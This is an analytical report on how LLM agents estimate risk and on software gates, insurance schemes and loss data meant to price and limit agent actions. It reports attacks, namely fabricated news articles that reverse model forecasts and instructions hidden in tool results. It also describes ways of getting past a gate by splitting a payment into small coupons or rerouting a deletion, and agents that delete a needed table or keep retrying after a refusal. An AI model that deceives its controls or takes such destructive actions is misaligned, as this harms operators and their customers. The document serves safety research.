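Most agents take many steps, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate probabilities for each step don't guarantee an accurate probability for the whole task. Suppose two steps depend on the same coin flip, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the true chance is zero.

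In practice, overconfidence caused more error than this kind of dependence. Suppose an agent claims 95% confidence in each of four independent steps but is right 80% of the time. Multiplying its claims gives 81% for the whole task, but the true figure is 41%, so it is 15 points too confident about each step and 40 points too confident about the task. Lin and colleagues found a similar increase in chains of four unrelated questions, where calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 per step to 0.36–0.53 for the chain. A correction fitted to other chains removed most of the error.

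Errors in estimating small failure probabilities also compound. If an agent underestimates both the chance of deleting a live table and the chance of a failed backup by a factor of three, its estimate of the chance that both happen is nine times too low.

Lin and colleagues also ran agents on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps and asked at each step how likely the whole task was to succeed.

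| Model | Average forecast, first ten steps | Average forecast, last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 points too low | 42 points too high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 points too high | 83 points too high |

Successful runs tended to finish early, so most runs still going after 40 steps were failures, but the models' forecasts didn't reflect this. The number of steps taken so far predicted success better than either model's forecast. Llama's forecasts tended to be higher for runs that failed than for those that succeeded. Qwen's confidence in the first mistaken action in a run averaged 86%, and only 10% of runs with a mistake went on to succeed.

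Using a more capable model didn't fix the poor calibration. On a separate set of questions that take several searches to answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated.

None of these experiments tested probabilities near 1 in 100,000, so good calibration on exam questions is only weak evidence that an agent can accurately estimate the probability of a database wipe.

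### Evidence that contains no information

A model's estimate also depends on what it has just read. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether a market price would be higher on a later date, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody could know. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when shown only the question and 54.0% of the time when also shown a full panel of technical indicators.

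In a second set of market questions, Aggarwal replaced real figures with invented ones. The models gave a probability 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number was false. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability 4% of the time with the short panel and 63% with the full one. Four models never gave a probability, though one of them mostly produced unreadable output. Three others nearly always gave one.

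The 54.0% figure overstates the problem because Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment, even one close to 50%. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% lowers the figure to 7.5%. Software that applied the rule to an answer of 53% would correctly treat it as nearly a coin flip. Still, the probabilities the models gave after seeing the full panel were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

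Asking the model to first judge whether anyone could know the answer cut the rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. Telling the model to be thorough cut the rate only to 47.6%. Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline questions whose answers no one could know, but the training failed when the required format left no room for reasoning. A gate that accepts only a dollar figure could cause the same failure.

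An attacker can also plant false evidence. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that on every frontier model they tested, a single fabricated news article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. Agents modeled on two leading forecasting systems retrieved the article in about 90% of runs. Average accuracy barely changed because the attacker's guess was sometimes right, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would miss the attack.

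In an example from *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), five fabricated articles raised a model's estimate of the probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. A prediction market had put the probability at 9%. Accepting articles only from approved publishers blocked most such attacks, unless the attacker faked an approved publisher's name.

A fraudster could use the same method to lower an agent's loss estimate, for instance by claiming in an email that the bank can reverse a transfer. The agent should check this claim with the bank's own system.

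### Extreme payoffs

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance halves each time the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds $1 to the mean prize, which is therefore infinite. The prize distribution has a tail as heavy as that of a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.

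In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the most they would pay to play. Nearly all gave a modest figure, as people do. The median was $10 or $20, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed.

A second test casts doubt on whether this was sensible caution about a heavy tail. The researchers stopped the game after 20 tosses, which limits the prize and lowers the mean to $21. This change can only make the game worse for the player, yet at least 25 of the 28 models now bid the full $21. More than half of that mean comes from prizes of $2,048 or more, which a player has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning. The models seem to have calculated the mean when it was finite and given a conventional answer when it was infinite.

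In another version, the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. About half of the models offered $100 per game, which stakes all $10,000. A typical player would win back around a tenth of that. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off and had to reply with a single number, so they might do better if they could reason before answering.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between two gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it much less reliably, and their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons among open models suggest that training in mathematics explains much of the difference.

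Every model chose the gamble with the higher average less often when the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Loss records are also lists of past outcomes. The experiment used only three pairs of gambles, so the exact figures may not carry over to other choices.

Like the expected-loss rule, a model that reliably picks the option with the higher average gives no extra weight to ruin. Training can make a model more cautious, but caution learned at small stakes only partly carries over to large ones. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on imaginary gambles with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and 70% after the best training methods. Even then,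 it took the risky option about 30% of the time, which is far too often if one bad outcome would bankrupt the operator.

### Estimating the size of a loss

A few studies have asked models how large a harm would be. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine security experts and a panel of language models estimated how AI would change the risk from a type of cyberattack. The models' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, were close to the experts'. But the models often gave much lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. They were also less uncertain than the experts.

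Understating the uncertainty lowers the estimated expected loss even when the central estimate is right. Suppose two estimators both put the median damage from a breach at $1 million. One gives a 90% range of $100,000 to $10 million, and the other gives $500,000 to $2 million. If the damage is lognormal, the mean is about $2.7 million for the first and $1.1 million for the second. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of a breach, the expected loss is about $270 on the first estimate and $110 on the second, so an action worth $200 passes the expected-loss rule only on the second.

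Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had more encouraging results with panels of simulated experts based on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The panels predicted how often AI agents would succeed at security tasks, with an average error of about five percentage points for those two models. Unlike heavy-tailed losses, however, success rates can't exceed 100%, and the panels were given other agents' results. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the right answer was outside the range of those results. The largest losses are also outside the range of earlier data. The panels' stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

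Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three earlier studies of human experts. The models agreed with the experts on most quantities and disagreed most on open-ended counts and distant forecasts. The researchers traced one gap in a ransomware study to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after the question was clarified. An operator who asks for "the cost of a breach" should therefore specify whose costs count and over what period.

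In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts. These were ratings rather than dollar amounts, and the experts may have been too pessimistic. None of these studies compared a model's dollar estimate with a later loss, so they can't show whether the models or the experts were more accurate.

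### Harm to people against business goals

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested how models weigh harms that have no agreed price. Each model played a manager choosing between an option that met a business target but harmed people and a safe option that missed the target. In a control set, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and its benefit clearly exceeded the damage.

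| Model | Chose not to harm people | Met the target when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

The right-hand column is the better test of the expected-loss rule, because ManagerBench counts harming people as wrong no matter how large the benefit. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up the target 87% of the time to protect objects worth less than the target. An operator might welcome that caution in an agent with access to a live database, but it would be expensive in one that issues $15 refunds.

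All the models made safe choices more often when the share of people harmed rose from 5% to 15%. When the business benefit rose from 10% to 50%, GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models chose harmful options more often, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. The models judged the harm of each option much as people did, so they differed mainly in how much weight they gave it. For some models, a prompt stressing the target cut the rate of safe choices by ten percentage points or more.

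*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a way to work out a model's implied prices from its choices between outcomes such as saving different numbers of lives. For each good, researchers fit the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity and U is how much the model values it. The amounts of two goods with the same U then give an exchange rate. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

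These rates may not be stable, since Ge and colleagues found that conversational models' choices depend on order and wording. The logarithm also fits the expected-loss rule poorly. It counts an increase from 100 deaths to 1,000 the same as an increase from 1 to 10, whereas the rule counts it as 100 times worse. An operator who lets the model weigh such harms adopts whatever rates the model has, which aren't written down anywhere.

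### What the tests gave the models

Most of these experiments supplied the costs, and several supplied the odds as well.

| Experiment | Some of the newest models tested | What the model was given |
|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5-397B | Accuracy and, in some tests, relative costs |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini | Penalty for an error |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Penalty for an error |
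| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Odds and payoffs |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Payoffs, with odds or past outcomes |
| Simhi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of the harm and of the benefit |
| Aggarwal | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Market data, some of it invented |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-9B | A task, with no costs |
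| Lorenz and Fritz | GPT-5.1, Kimi K2.5 | Background evidence |

By December 2026, developers had released stronger models than any in the table. These are probably better at comparing costs, since training in mathematics improved that skill. There is less reason to expect better estimates of rare losses, because greater capability didn't reliably improve calibration in these experiments and the missing loss data still aren't available.

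A deployed agent usually has to estimate the costs itself, and correct arithmetic won't fix a bad estimate. Suppose an agent can pay $4 to ask a clerk about a refund. It assumes that a wrong refund costs $16, but this one covers a business customer's whole account, and a mistake would cost $2,000. From its $16 estimate, the agent correctly calculates that it should issue the refund without asking if the refund is at least 75% likely to be right. The chance is exactly 75%, so the agent issues the refund, which saves $4 but carries an expected loss of $500.

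## Trials of software that prices each agent action

In 2026 several research groups tested software that estimates what an agent's action could cost and then decides whether to allow it. They used simulators, recorded runs and test databases, and none of them compared a predicted loss with one that a real company had suffered. (Examples without a named source are invented.)

### How the Actuarial Action Interface works

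The Actuarial Action Interface, which Chen describes in *Insuring Every Action*, is a gate between an agent and its tools. The agent has no passwords of its own, so it can propose actions such as payments or deletions but can't carry them out. The interface handles each proposal in five steps.

1. It puts the action into one of the seven classes below, using the tool's specification and ignoring the agent's own description. An action that fits several classes goes into the last one that fits.
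2. It looks up the safe default for that class. In three classes the default is the action itself, which then goes ahead at no charge.
3. For the other classes, it estimates how much more the action could lose than its default would, and adds a safety margin. The result is the reserve.
4. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the interface deducts it and issues a permit for that one action. If not, it carries out the safe default or passes the decision to a person.
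5. Just before the action runs, it checks that the data hasn't changed since it set the price. If the data has changed, it prices the action again or falls back on the default.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Change an address | Record the change without making it |
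| Destructive | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | The action itself |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

If a proposal is ambiguous, the interface lists up to five plausible readings and uses the most expensive one. It refunds nothing when an action turns out well, so the budget runs down even if nothing goes wrong.

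This guarantee covers the losses themselves, whereas the one in Chen's *Foundations* limited only the total price of the actions. If the chances of each action losing more than its reserve add up to no more than 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that total losses never exceed total reserves. Chen divides the 5% equally, so over 100 actions each reserve can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too small. Chen leaves it to later work to test on new data whether the reserves meet that standard.

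### The refund simulation

Chen first tried the interface on five simulated customer-service requests, including a routine refund, a suspected fraud and a request to delete an account. The simulator charges for wrongful refunds and for wrongly refusing a legitimate customer. "Authority released" is the share of actions that the gate let through, weighted toward riskier classes and larger sums. Budgets are in Chen's reserve units.

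| Control | Authority released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The fixed cap and the budget of 700 released about the same authority, but the mean loss under the budget was about half as large. This is the best evidence for the interface, but it is weak because, with five requests, one decision can change the average considerably. The rise from $52 to $147 is a total of $475 across the five requests, which could come from a single refund. A better-chosen cap might also have reduced the difference.

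Chen charged for wrongful refusals so that a gate that blocks every action wouldn't score best. But the tightest budget still had the lowest loss, even though it withheld 80% of the authority. An operator who chose a budget by loss alone would pick that one, so the simulator probably puts too low a price on refusing or delaying a customer.

### Budgets that act like permissions

For databases, Chen recorded 360 runs by three language models and replayed each one under different budgets, changing only the gate's settings. With a budget of 5,250, there were no losses. At 6,250, the mean loss was $227 and no run deleted a table. At 6,500, 53% of the runs deleted a table and the mean loss rose to $947, about 88% of what the models lost without a gate.

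The jump occurs because deleting a table needs a reserve of about 6,400. In effect, the budget controlled whether the agent could delete tables, and an administrator could have got much the same result by revoking its permission to do so. Pricing is more useful for actions that vary in size, such as refunds.

Chen also replayed public recordings of agents doing retail and airline customer service. The budget needed to release half of the authority ranged from 289 for refunds to 6,457 for databases, a 22-fold spread. Chen attributes the spread to how hard the worst actions in each setting are to reverse. Elsewhere Chen puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested, although the gate released 55% of the authority at 8,000.

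That fairly describes how Chen set the reserves, but it isn't an independent finding about risk. Dividing each figure by the average reserve needed to allow every priced action in that setting gives results from 0.56 to 1.44, less than a threefold spread. Most of the 22-fold difference therefore comes from the size of the reserves assigned to the actions.

### What models do after a refusal

In a live trial, three models attempted two tasks on a real test database. One was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. Each model tried each task five times at each setting.

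With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs ($1,350 per run for the table and $700 for the rows), though a call to the model also failed in one of them. This result was inevitable because the budget couldn't cover either harmful action. It shows that the software enforces its limits, but not that the reserves were right. With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table every time. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs and never proposed deleting it in the other three.

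The models often tried again after a refusal, making an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals that needed a reserve. GPT-5.4-mini was the most persistent of the three on the table task, with 2.0, and the least persistent on the rows, with 1.2. GPT-4.1-mini was the least persistent on the table task and the most persistent on the rows, so an operator can't assume a model will be equally persistent on different tasks.

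If a gate's estimates are noisy, an agent can get more bad actions admitted by retrying them. The earlier gate that wrongly admitted 21% of a class of bad actions would admit about 51% if the agent could try each one up to three times, with an independent error each time. Chen's interface avoids this by using the same random numbers whenever it prices the same action in the same state, so retrying doesn't change the price, though a different action can still get a different one.

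In stress tests, Chen also found two ways around an earlier version of the rules. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, but ten $50 coupons needed none, because each was under the cap for small payments. An agent could also send a command to delete a table through a general-purpose tool. The gate classed this as an external commitment, set a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000, and let it run. Chen closed the first gap by adding up related payments and approving them as a bundle, and the second by reading the command itself before pricing it. Both fixes worked in the tests, but an operator would have to find the equivalent gaps in its own tools.

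### Pricing a run from its log

Xu and colleagues price a whole run of an agent instead of a single action. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, combines the log of the agent's tool calls with facts about the customer and the task. Fixed rules do the scoring. Each action gets

score = irreversibility × (weighted average of four other ratings).

The four ratings cover how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, how early in the run the action comes, and how clearly the log would link a loss to the agent. Irreversibility ranges from 0 for reading a file, which therefore scores 0, to 1 for a permanent deletion.

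In one of their examples, an agent fixes a fault in how a program reads dates and then converts a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing and score 0. The edit to the program scores 0.08, and the database conversion scores 0.9 × 0.69, or 0.62. The score for the run, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the worst actions, which gives 0.29. The chance of a failure is then

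p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)),

or about 22%. This treats the conversion as the only one of the "worst actions". Elsewhere Xu and colleagues average the worst fifth of the actions, which would be two here and would lower the chance to about 13%.

With these settings, p can't fall below 4.7%, the value for a run in which the agent only reads files. The formula therefore can't represent a 1-in-100,000 chance of a database wipe. Someone could choose other settings, but would then need data on events that rare.

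The next step turns the probability into an expected insured loss:

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the most the policy will pay. The customer bears a share ρ of the rest, and v reduces the figure when the log wouldn't clearly show that the agent was responsible.

The gate intervenes when doing so would reduce the expected insured loss by at least the extra cost of the intervention. Xu and colleagues put that cost at $80 for reviewing a coding agent's work.

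### What a tail loading adds

An insurer that charged only the expected loss would have nothing in hand for a bad year. Xu and colleagues therefore set the premium at

(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × expected shortfall.

The first term of the premium is the expected loss increased by an ordinary margin, θ. The second is a tail loading, an extra charge equal to λ times the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the database conversion, the expected loss is 22.1% of $29,200, or $6,453. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3, an expected shortfall of $18,327 and $50 for administration, the premium is $12,324.

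That shortfall is too low. If 22% of outcomes are losses averaging $29,200, the worst 5% are all losses and must average at least that much. The premium should be about $15,600 or more.

For rare losses, the loading adds no information beyond the expected loss. If an action causes a loss less than 5% of the time, every loss it can cause is among the worst 5% of outcomes, and the expected shortfall is exactly 20 times the expected loss. The premium, before administration, is then 7.05 times the expected loss, whatever the shape of the tail, so any error in the expected loss produces a proportional error in the premium. A 4% chance of losing $500 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million both have an expected loss of $20, so both cost $141 to insure.

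The tail loading had a larger effect in Xu and colleagues' simulated insurance market, where 7% to 15% of tasks failed. They counted an insurer as solvent if a period's premiums covered its claims and administration without outside capital. Without a tail loading, the insurer was solvent in a few percent of the simulations, even with a larger ordinary margin. It was solvent in 23.8% of simulations with λ at 0.3 and in 79.8% with λ at 1.

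At the higher price, with a λ of 0.3, only 14.8% of buyers took the cover, compared with 57.4% for a cheaper policy that would have bankrupted the insurer. Xu and colleagues tried other ways of giving the tail more weight, but no version with a λ of 0.3 was solvent more than about 43% of the time. They conclude that insurers also need payment limits or reinsurance.

### What the $569 error measures

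In a simulation of 25,000 runs, using the same price for all customers gave a figure that differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Pricing each run from its log, customer and task reduced the error to $569.

Some of this improvement is possible without the log. The simulated financial tasks had an expected loss of about $75,200 each, compared with about $300 for document tasks, so any price that distinguished the two would beat a flat one. Xu and colleagues report that pricing by customer and task alone helped, but less than pricing that also used the log.

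The simulator also made the logs unusually informative, because it drew a true probability of failure for each run and then generated the agent's actions from that probability with a little noise. As a result, the estimated probabilities ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. The method was much weaker on 5,000 real coding runs, where it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

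More importantly for heavy tails, the target was each run's expected loss, which the simulator knows exactly but an insurer would have to estimate from claims. In the simulation, 15% of financial tasks cause a loss, and these losses follow a lognormal distribution with an average of about $501,000 and a standard deviation almost three times as large. An insurer would need claims data from about 1.1 million tasks to estimate the average loss per task with a standard error of $569. Even this is easier than the Pareto cases considered earlier, because a lognormal distribution has a finite variance.

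Xu and colleagues also had experts check the labels on 300 real runs. A second expert accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. This is good evidence that the rules are understandable and sensible, although an expert who sees a suggested answer first may be more likely to agree with it. The reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of the runs and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit doesn't validate the dollar amounts.

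Their last main result uses 1,000 real recordings of coding agents. Reviewing the runs that the method flagged reduced the expected shortfall by 72%.

| Policy | Share of runs reviewed or stopped | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Intervene whenever a dangerous tool appears | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Intervene when the method says it pays | 18.8% | $3,069 |
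| Follow a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

The actions were real, but the losses came from the researchers' tables. Nobody reviewed the runs as they happened, so the calculation assumes that a review removes a set share of the expected loss. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, and with reviewers like that the reduction would be far smaller than 72%. The comparison between policies is more useful, because weaker reviewers would worsen the results of all three.

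### Where the largest losses went

Xu and colleagues prove that prices based on logs will beat flat prices once the insurer has seen enough runs. Leaving out logarithms and a term for the scale of the data, the number that is enough grows in proportion to

B⁴ × d / Δ².

B is the largest possible claim, d is the number of features in the pricing model, and Δ measures how much the log and customer details reveal about the expected claim. Multiplying B alone by ten multiplies the required number of runs by 10,000. Multiplying every claim by ten would also multiply Δ by 100, so the required number of runs would stay the same.

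With a heavy tail, the maximum loss can grow much more than the mean. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.1, raising the maximum loss from $100,000 to $1 million raises the mean from $4,690 to $5,990. If the differences between customers grow in the same proportion as the mean, the number of runs needed still rises about 3,800-fold. The theorem gives a sufficient number of runs, so a real insurer might manage with fewer. But if losses have no maximum, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a sufficient number exists.

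Xu and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a defined role, such as reviewing code with fixed permissions. This keeps d small but does not limit B. The policy limits B by capping the payout, by default, at 80% of the value of the customer's assets or $5,000, whichever is higher. For a typical coding customer, with $35,000 of assets at stake, the cap is $28,000. A wipe that cost $2 million would enter the calculation as $28,000, and the customer would bear the other $1,972,000.

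This is a reasonable way to write an insurance policy, and Xu and colleagues are open about it. They recommend payment limits for financial work and exclude open-ended agents.

An operator who also uses the insured loss to control an agent can skip reviews that are worth their cost. Suppose an action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the $2 million wipe, and an $80 review would reliably prevent it. The review saves $200 on average, so it is worth doing. But the expected insured loss is only $2.80, so the method would skip the review. An operator should use its full loss in the intervention rule and keep the insured loss for setting premiums.

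### Gates with a second test

Two other designs add a test for bad outcomes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AMV-Guard, a gate for agents that rely on facts stored in earlier sessions. For example, an old delivery address may be good enough for posting leaflets but not for sending jewellery.

They prove that higher stakes can move the best choice from acting, to checking, to refusing without a check. Suppose an agent is about to send a parcel, and there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date. Cancelling the delivery costs $20, and a $1 lookup gives the right answer 90% of the time. If sending the parcel to the wrong place would cost less than about $51, the agent should send it. Between $51 and about $1,540, it should look up the address first. Above that, it should cancel without checking, because a reassuring lookup would still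 leave a 1.2% chance that the address is wrong, which is too much risk for the lookup to be worth $1.

AMV-Guard allows an action only if it passes two tests. The expected loss must be below a limit and no higher than the cost of refusing. The chance of a loss above that limit must be no more than 5%. If an action fails either test, AMV-Guard looks for a check that could change the decision and is worth its price.

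In a simulated set of phone tools, two thirds of the actions were harmful when nobody checked them. AMV-Guard let no harmful action through in 600 test cases, each run three times, and allowed an action in 44% of the cases. A version that chose its checks in advance was equally safe but spent more on checking and allowed an action in 39%. A simpler version of AMV-Guard was tested in a second simulated environment, where 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action, compared with 19% without checks.

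No failures in 600 cases is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 200. The trial also used weights for events such as messaging the wrong person, rather than dollar amounts, so it provides little evidence about a gate that has to estimate losses in dollars.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, describe software that judges each step by the worst things an agent might do next. Before each step, the software has the agent's model generate several possible outputs. Fixed rules and an automated scorer give each output a risk score. The software takes a weighted average of the highest scores and compares it with a budget shared across the whole task. If the average is too high, the software rejects the step and lets the agent try something else. After a set number of retries, it ends the task with a safe reply.

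The defence reduced the average success rate across four models from 77% to 45% for malicious instructions in a user's request, and from 49% to 30% for instructions hidden in a tool's results. When Pan and colleagues replaced the average of the worst scores with the average of all scores, the success rates rose to 79% and 47%, close to the rates without a defence.

This striking result may be partly due to strictness. The average of the worst scores in a sample is always at least as high as the average of the whole sample, so using it with the same budget blocks more steps. But strictness can't explain the whole result, because the version that used the ordinary average also completed fewer normal tasks on three of the four models.

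The "tail" in this test is the range of outputs one model might produce, measured in points. It doesn't include bad luck after the model acts. If the model writes the same deletion command every time, the samples will look alike whether or not the backups work.

### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

The Agentic Risk Standard, published in April by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other companies, deals mainly with who pays after a failure. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its three layers. An escrow account holds the agent's fee until someone verifies the work. A provider whose agent handles a customer's money must first put up collateral. An underwriter can also agree, for a premium, to repay the customer if the agent fails.

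In Lichtenberg's example, a customer asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent loses it all on an unauthorized bet. If the fee was $20, escrow would return only that $20. Collateral of $10,000 would cover the loss, but the provider would have to set aside that much for every job in progress.

An underwriter that knew how often such jobs fail could cover it more cheaply. The fair premium is $5 if one job in 2,000 ends in a total loss, and $20, the whole fee, if one in 500 does. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 jobs in a row without a failure.

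One of the standard's authors told Fortune that it makes protection for users "deterministic, not probabilistic". This is true for the customer as long as the underwriter can pay, but the underwriter takes on the uncertainty. The authors accept that the real bottleneck will be pricing agents' risks accurately.

For simple currency exchange, the size of a loss is less of a problem than how often losses occur, because the agent can't lose more than the $10,000 it was given. If it can borrow to make larger bets, it can lose more than that.

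Xu and colleagues tested a premium loosely based on the standard and found that it maintained solvency in at most 4.5% of their simulations. The formula was their own version, so the result shows the risk of leaving out a tail loading but is only weak evidence against the standard itself.

### Two risks with the same expected loss

The designs differ most in how they treat rare losses. An action with a 10% chance of losing $200 and one with a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million both have an expected loss of $20, so the expected-loss rule treats them alike.

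| Measure | 10% chance of $200 | 1-in-100,000 chance of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: smallest reserve that satisfies the guarantee over 100 actions | $200 | $0 |
| Xu and colleagues: premium with no policy limit | $81 | $141 |
| Xu and colleagues: premium with a $28,000 limit | $81 | $2 |
| AMV-Guard: chance of losing more than $50, where the limit is 5% | 10% (fails) | 0.001% (passes) |
| Pan and colleagues: chance that 20 sampled outputs include the loss | 88% | 0.02% |
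| Agentic Risk Standard: full collateral | $200 | $2 million |

(The premiums leave out deductibles, administration and any discount for unclear responsibility. The row for Pan and colleagues assumes that the loss depends on the model's output.)

Chen's guarantee allows each of 100 reserves to fail 0.05% of the time, and the $2 million loss is much rarer than that. The interface may still charge for the loss, since the reserve starts from an estimate of the action's price, but the guarantee would hold even if the interface charged nothing. If the guarantee covers more than 5,000 such actions, the permitted failure rate per action drops below 1 in 100,000 and the required reserve rises from nothing to $2 million. An operator who wants protection from rare losses therefore has to set the guarantee over a long run of actions and accept that a few of them will use up the budget.

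AMV-Guard's second test catches the frequent $200 loss but misses the rare $2 million loss that could close the company. Only its first test, on the expected loss, takes the $2 million into account, and that test requires an estimate of the mean, which is hard to get when losses are heavy-tailed. An underwriter needs the same estimate unless a policy limit caps the payout.

Collateral is the exception, because the amount depends on the largest possible loss, not its probability. Few providers would put up $2 million so that an agent could save $40 of clerical work. But if protected copies limit the cost of a wipe to $20,000, then $20,000 of collateral is enough whether the chance of a wipe is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000.

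## What loss records and insurers show about the tail

AI agents haven't been in use long enough to leave a loss record that shows how heavy their tail is. The closest substitutes are records of cyber losses and of banks' operational losses, which also come from failures of software, staff and controls. Most published estimates from these records put the tail index near or below 1, although analysts disagree and the records have large gaps. (Examples without a named source are invented.)

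### Measured tails

In 2004, Marco Moscadelli estimated the tail of bank losses from data that the Basel Committee had collected. Chen and Wang report that his estimates of the tail index were below 1 in six of eight business lines, but only two were far enough below 1 to rule out a finite mean with 95% confidence.

Studies of cyber losses have used several kinds of records. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, took cyber events from an operational-risk database and modelled the extreme ones separately. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used losses from 2008 to 2020 collected by Advisen, a commercial data provider. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* also used Advisen's data. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints about cyber attacks, 87% of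 which concerned fraud.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) starts from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024 and uses a language model to find more than 150 events that each hit at least two organizations. Claims show only the insured part of a loss, so the paper measures each event by its number of victims instead of its cost.

| Source | What it measured | Tail index |
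|---|---|---|
| Moscadelli | Bank operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Eling and Wirfs | Cyber losses in an operational-risk database | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | Advisen cyber losses | mostly below 0.5 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims per cyber event | 0.74 |
| *Building up Cyber Resilience* | Cyber complaints | 1.24 |
| Cyentia | Advisen cyber losses | none (lognormal, so the mean is finite) |

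These studies don't all report the same quantity. Henderson and colleagues report 1.74, which is α + 1, where α is the tail index. *Building up Cyber Resilience* reports 0.81, which is 1/α. Someone who used both numbers as α in the formula for the mean would find a finite mean for the first and an infinite one for the second, when the reverse is true.

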